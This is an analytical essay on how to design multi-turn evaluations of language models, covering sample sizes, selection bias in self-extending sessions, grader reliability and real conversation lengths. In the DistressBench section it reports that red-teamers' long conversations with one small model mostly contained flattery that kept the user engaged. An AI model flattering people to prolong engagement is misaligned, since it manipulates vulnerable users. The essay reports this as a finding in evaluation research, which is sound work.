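A single-turn benchmark measures how often a model fails a fresh request. A fixed-length session shows whether that rate changes by turn 10 or turn 50. A self-extending session measures how long the model lasts before a stopping rule ends the session. An evaluator who needs only the failure rate can usually get it with less compute from separate prompts, because the model doesn't have to reread a long conversation before each reply.

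### How many turns a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a model that fails 2% of turns from one that fails 1%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equal models. If turns are independent, the number of graded turns needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

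where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Here n is about 2,300. The grouping makes no difference, so 2,300 separate prompts, 77 sessions of 30 turns and 23 sessions of 100 turns would all do equally well.

| Failure rates | Graded turns per model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 40 and 20 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

The number of failures needed hardly changes, so if failure rates fall tenfold, the comparison needs roughly ten times as many turns. IFEval's 541 prompts are enough for the first comparison but far too few for the second.

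Self-extending sessions with a patience of 1 need almost the same total number of turns. To separate failure rates of 1% and 2%, each model would need about 33 sessions, or 3,300 turns for the better model and 1,650 for the other. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the failure rates in advance, because the sessions lengthen as models improve. But this advantage comes from testing until enough failures have occurred, which an evaluator could also do with separate prompts. Sending them until each model had failed 33 times would provide just as much information about the failure rates.

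Giving both models the same prompts can further reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where the better model fails only on prompts that the weaker model also fails, about 780 prompts would be enough. Self-extending sessions get less of this reduction because the weaker model never receives the later turns.

Turns in the same session are rarely independent, which usually makes long sessions less efficient. If the results of any two turns in a session have correlation ρ, sessions of m turns need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many turns in total as independent turns would. With 30-turn sessions and a correlation of only 0.05, the number needed rises from 2,300 to about 5,700.

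Long sessions add information only where one turn affects another. In the first version of EvolIF, for example, GPT-5 failed far more often straight after a failure than after a success, a pattern that separate prompts could not reveal.

How a model behaves after a mistake becomes harder to measure with ordinary sessions as models improve. A model that fails 1% of the time produces about 23 failures in 2,300 turns, so there are only about 23 chances to see what it does next. If it failed half of those next turns, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. A fixed-length test that writes a mistake into the history and checks the next reply, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did, would give a more precise answer with far fewer turns.

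### Weak and strong models face different turns

A self-extending test reaches its late turns only if the model keeps succeeding, so a strong model's score includes requests that a weak model never received. This can distort success rates for particular types of constraint.

Suppose patience is set to 3 and each of 100 scripts contains two bullet-point requests, an easy one at turn 3 and a hard one at turn 15. Every session reaches turn 3, but only 80 of the strong model's sessions and 20 of the weak model's reach turn 15.

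| Model | Easy request, turn 3 | Hard request, turn 15 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 of 100 | 48 of 80 | 138 of 180 (77%) |
| Weak | 85 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 95 of 120 (79%) |

The weak model does worse on both requests but gets the higher overall score, because most of its attempts were at the easy one.

The EvolIF results by constraint group could contain the same distortion. Grok-4-Fast scored highest of the ten models on bullet points, but its sessions were only half as long as GPT-5's. If bullet-point requests get harder later in the scripts, part of Grok-4-Fast's lead may come from its sessions ending before the harder requests.

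Comparing the models at turn 15 alone wouldn't solve the problem. The weak model's 20 remaining sessions probably come from the easier scripts, so its 50% success rate at that turn is likely too high. Comparing the models only on turns that both reached gives them identical requests, but it still selects scripts on which the weak model did unusually well.

A fixed-length test avoids this by having every model complete every turn. Evaluators can still apply a stopping rule to the results afterwards, as EvoWeb does, and EvolIF could work the same way up to a chosen turn. The drawback is that evaluators must also run the turns after a session would have ended.

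The distortion fades as error rates fall, because almost every session then reaches turn 15 regardless of which model is tested. But the two designs then produce nearly the same data.

### Finding out why a model failed

When a session ends at turn 12, its length doesn't show whether the model forgot an old requirement, used outdated information or simply can't count keywords. The strongest fixed-length alternative for this purpose comes from Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, published in July. They wrote 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, each of which tests for one of six kinds of failure:

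- forgetting a detail that the user mentioned in passing
- missing some of a large number of precise requirements
- using a value that the user has since changed
- choosing the wrong items when several conditions apply
- acting before the agreed conditions have been met
- misreading a word such as "it" that refers to something much earlier

In one dialogue, the user complains at turn 2 about cat hair on the couch. More than 40 turns about skincare, television and yoga follow. At turn 45 the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A list that includes any flower toxic to cats scores zero.

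Ye and colleagues decide on the correct answer and the marking criteria before they add the irrelevant turns. They then check that none of the added turns changes or reveals the answer. In a task where the user is a seventh-grade pupil, for example, they reject any added turn that implies the user is an adult. An evaluator could therefore run the task with and without the added turns and know that the correct answer was the same.

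The models had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.0% on remembering details, close to GPT-5.5's leading 71.2%, but only 53.8% on tracking changed values, where Grok 4.5 scored 90.0%. In the dialogues that test this tracking, the history contains the model's own earlier replies, and Gemini's replies included old values alongside the new ones.

Removing those replies from the history helped models on tasks that required tracking changed values but hurt them on tasks that required remembering details mentioned in passing. A score based only on session length would combine these two effects.

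With about 35 dialogues for each kind of failure, the standard error of a score can be as large as 8 points. The 36-point gap between Gemini and Grok on changed values is therefore convincing, but GPT-5.5's 3-point lead over Gemini on remembering details could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues warn that 209 tasks are too few to rank models with close scores, and they found no significant difference between the top two models overall, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

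GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 41.1% of its final replies. Ye and colleagues selected the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty and for how well they separated models, so the result doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 fails in ordinary use.

Targeted dialogues become more valuable as failures get rarer. A model that failed 1% of EvolIF's 4,519 scripted turns would produce about 45 failures, an average of fewer than four for each of the 12 constraint groups, which is too few to identify a weakness. Dialogues built around a known weakness can produce many more failures from the same number of turns, although they will also saturate eventually and need replacing.

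### Grading every reply

A self-extending session can continue only after each reply has been graded. A program can check a word limit, but many important qualities need human judgment, and experts may disagree about them when grading individual replies.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *DistressBench*, which tests how models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. It has 718 simulated conversations, of which 299 have a single turn and nearly all the rest have three. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and, for each conversation, approved a list of criteria that apply only to the final reply, such as whether it names a suitable crisis service.

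Three clinicians also rated 492 individual replies for overall safety and fitness to send. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same clinicians reached 0.64 on the criteria for final replies. Rein and colleagues therefore dropped the turn-by-turn ratings and made no claim about whether models get worse during a conversation.

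The two figures come from different kinds of judgment. The clinicians gave each turn an overall rating, but checked the final reply against one specific criterion at a time. Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. On criteria about disclaimers, for instance, the clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.27. If almost all the replies were safe, the clinicians may have agreed reasonably often despite the figure of 0.03.

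The result is still a reason not to use a general impression of each reply to decide when a session ends. Specific criteria would probably help, since a panel of three models applying them to final replies agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of about 0.73. But each conversation needed almost ten criteria for one reply, so a 20-turn session would need nearly 200 at that rate.

Whoever writes the scoring rules would also have to decide whether the model must repeat good advice. In a sample of conversations where the model recognised the crisis but missed a recommended resource, the model had offered a route to help earlier in 21% of the multi-turn cases but left it out of the final reply. A rule that checks each reply separately would fail that final reply, even though the user already had the information.

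However, short tests may miss serious problems. Rein and colleagues also had people trained to provoke failures hold 20 conversations of about 40 turns each with one small model. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery that kept the user engaged. The labels cover whole conversations, so they don't show when the model first went wrong. Long sessions are useful here even though nobody can yet grade them reliably turn by turn.

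Marking errors matter more as models improve. If a model gets 0.5% of its replies wrong and the checker wrongly fails 2% of the correct ones, about four out of five recorded failures are the checker's mistakes. In a fixed test, those errors raise every model's failure count by about the same amount, but in a self-extending test they also determine which turns a model gets to attempt.

### How long real conversations last

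Most conversations with chatbots are short. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 real conversations, has a median of two turns and an average of 4.62. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzes such data by product and gives medians of three turns for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and one for Perplexity.

Customer service conversations are also usually short. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) examined 4,000 real conversations with a company's AI agents and found a median of three user messages. About a quarter had only one, and the 95th percentile was ten. In EvolIF, by comparison, half of GPT-5's sessions were still running at around turn 15.

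The Gemini conversations in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* have a median of three turns, so a test of three turns or fewer represents the typical conversation better than a long session does. But the conversations average 11.2 turns, which means the shorter half can contain at most 13% of all the turns. An evaluator who cares about the average reply, rather than the typical conversation, has good reason to test longer sessions.

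Coding sessions tend to be longer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session.

Simulated sessions can be too long or too short. In *Screen Before You Serve*, simulated customers sent a median of six messages, twice the median for real customers. The simulated coding sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) average about seven user messages, roughly half the average in SWE-chat, though the tasks differ.

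As models improve, self-extending sessions get longer and less like ordinary use. A model that fails 5% of turns independently would last 20 turns on average with a patience of 1, and far longer with a patience of 3. Twenty turns is already twice the 95th-percentile length of the customer-service chats. The share of three-turn conversations without errors would be more relevant to most users. That share is 86% for this model and 97% for one that fails 1% of turns.

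### Do users leave after three failures?

The evidence on this is mixed. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a study of real programming conversations, found that repeated failures led users to end some conversations abruptly, and that conversations rarely recovered from a bad start. These findings support the general idea behind EvolIF's patience rule.

In *MonitrLLM* (2026), people reported whether their own conversations with language models had failed. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages (median 4) and successful ones averaged 3.12 (median 2), so people evidently often try again before they give up. These lengths are still consistent with a patience of 3, since someone who received one good reply and then three bad ones would have sent four messages. The data would need to include the result of each turn to show how many failures came in a row.

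Developers who use coding agents seem more persistent. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. Even so, a language model gave 87.5% of all the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. An objection isn't necessarily a failure, since it may concern a small detail in otherwise useful work. Baumann and colleagues also warn that sessions may be missing if the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. Those sessions would best show when people leave.

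Other benchmarks model a user's patience differently. In *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), the simulated user gives up on a single goal after several turns without progress and can continue with the others, whereas patience in EvolIF carries over between topics. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a confidence score that rises or falls each round. The session ends when the score reaches zero, as if the user had switched to another product.

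The type of user can also make a large difference, which a single patience setting can't represent. In SWE-Journey, coding models passed an average of more than 75% of the tests for requested features when the simulated user was a software architect, but less than 25% when the user couldn't code.

Patience can also run out when nothing has gone wrong. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark in which the simulated user normally starts with 10 units of patience. Each clarifying question uses 2 units and each rejected proposal uses 4, while searching and other tool use use none. After five questions, no patience is left and the agent must give a final answer based on what it knows.

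Asking questions was still worthwhile. On retail customer-service tasks, an agent that never asked succeeded 49.9% of the time, and one with a simple strategy for asking succeeded 67.6% of the time. In online shopping, the gain was only about two points. EvolIF can't measure this trade-off because its user never answers questions.

These figures aren't measurements of real people either. Zhang and colleagues describe the settings for their user types as stress tests, not estimates of how common such users are. None of these studies shows that three failures is a general limit.

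### Choosing a design

Kim and colleagues base their simulated user on recordings of real coding sessions. It writes new messages instead of resending the recorded ones, because a complaint makes no sense if the new agent didn't make the same mistake. Of the simulators they compared, theirs wrote the replies most similar to those of real users, but similarity fell from 53.2 to 44.9 out of 100 when it had to write three replies in a row instead of one. In long sessions, the simulated user may therefore drift away from the behavior of the real one.

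Such replays can still help someone choose a tool. When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions with three different agents, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. The best design depends on the decision that the result has to support:

| Purpose | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Measure how often a model breaks one type of constraint | Single-turn prompts, with enough of them for the expected failure rate |
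| Rank strong models that seldom fail | Separate prompts until each model has failed a set number of times |
| Compare models at late turns | Fixed-length sessions in which every model completes every turn |
| Find out why a model fails in long conversations | Fixed dialogues that each test one kind of failure |
| Test recovery when mistakes are rare | Fixed histories that contain a planted mistake |
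| Assess replies that need expert judgment | Short conversations with specific criteria for the final reply |
| Measure how long a model lasts under a stated tolerance for failure | Self-extending sessions with reliable automatic marking |
| Choose an agent for a particular person's work | Replays of that person's sessions with a simulated user who reacts |
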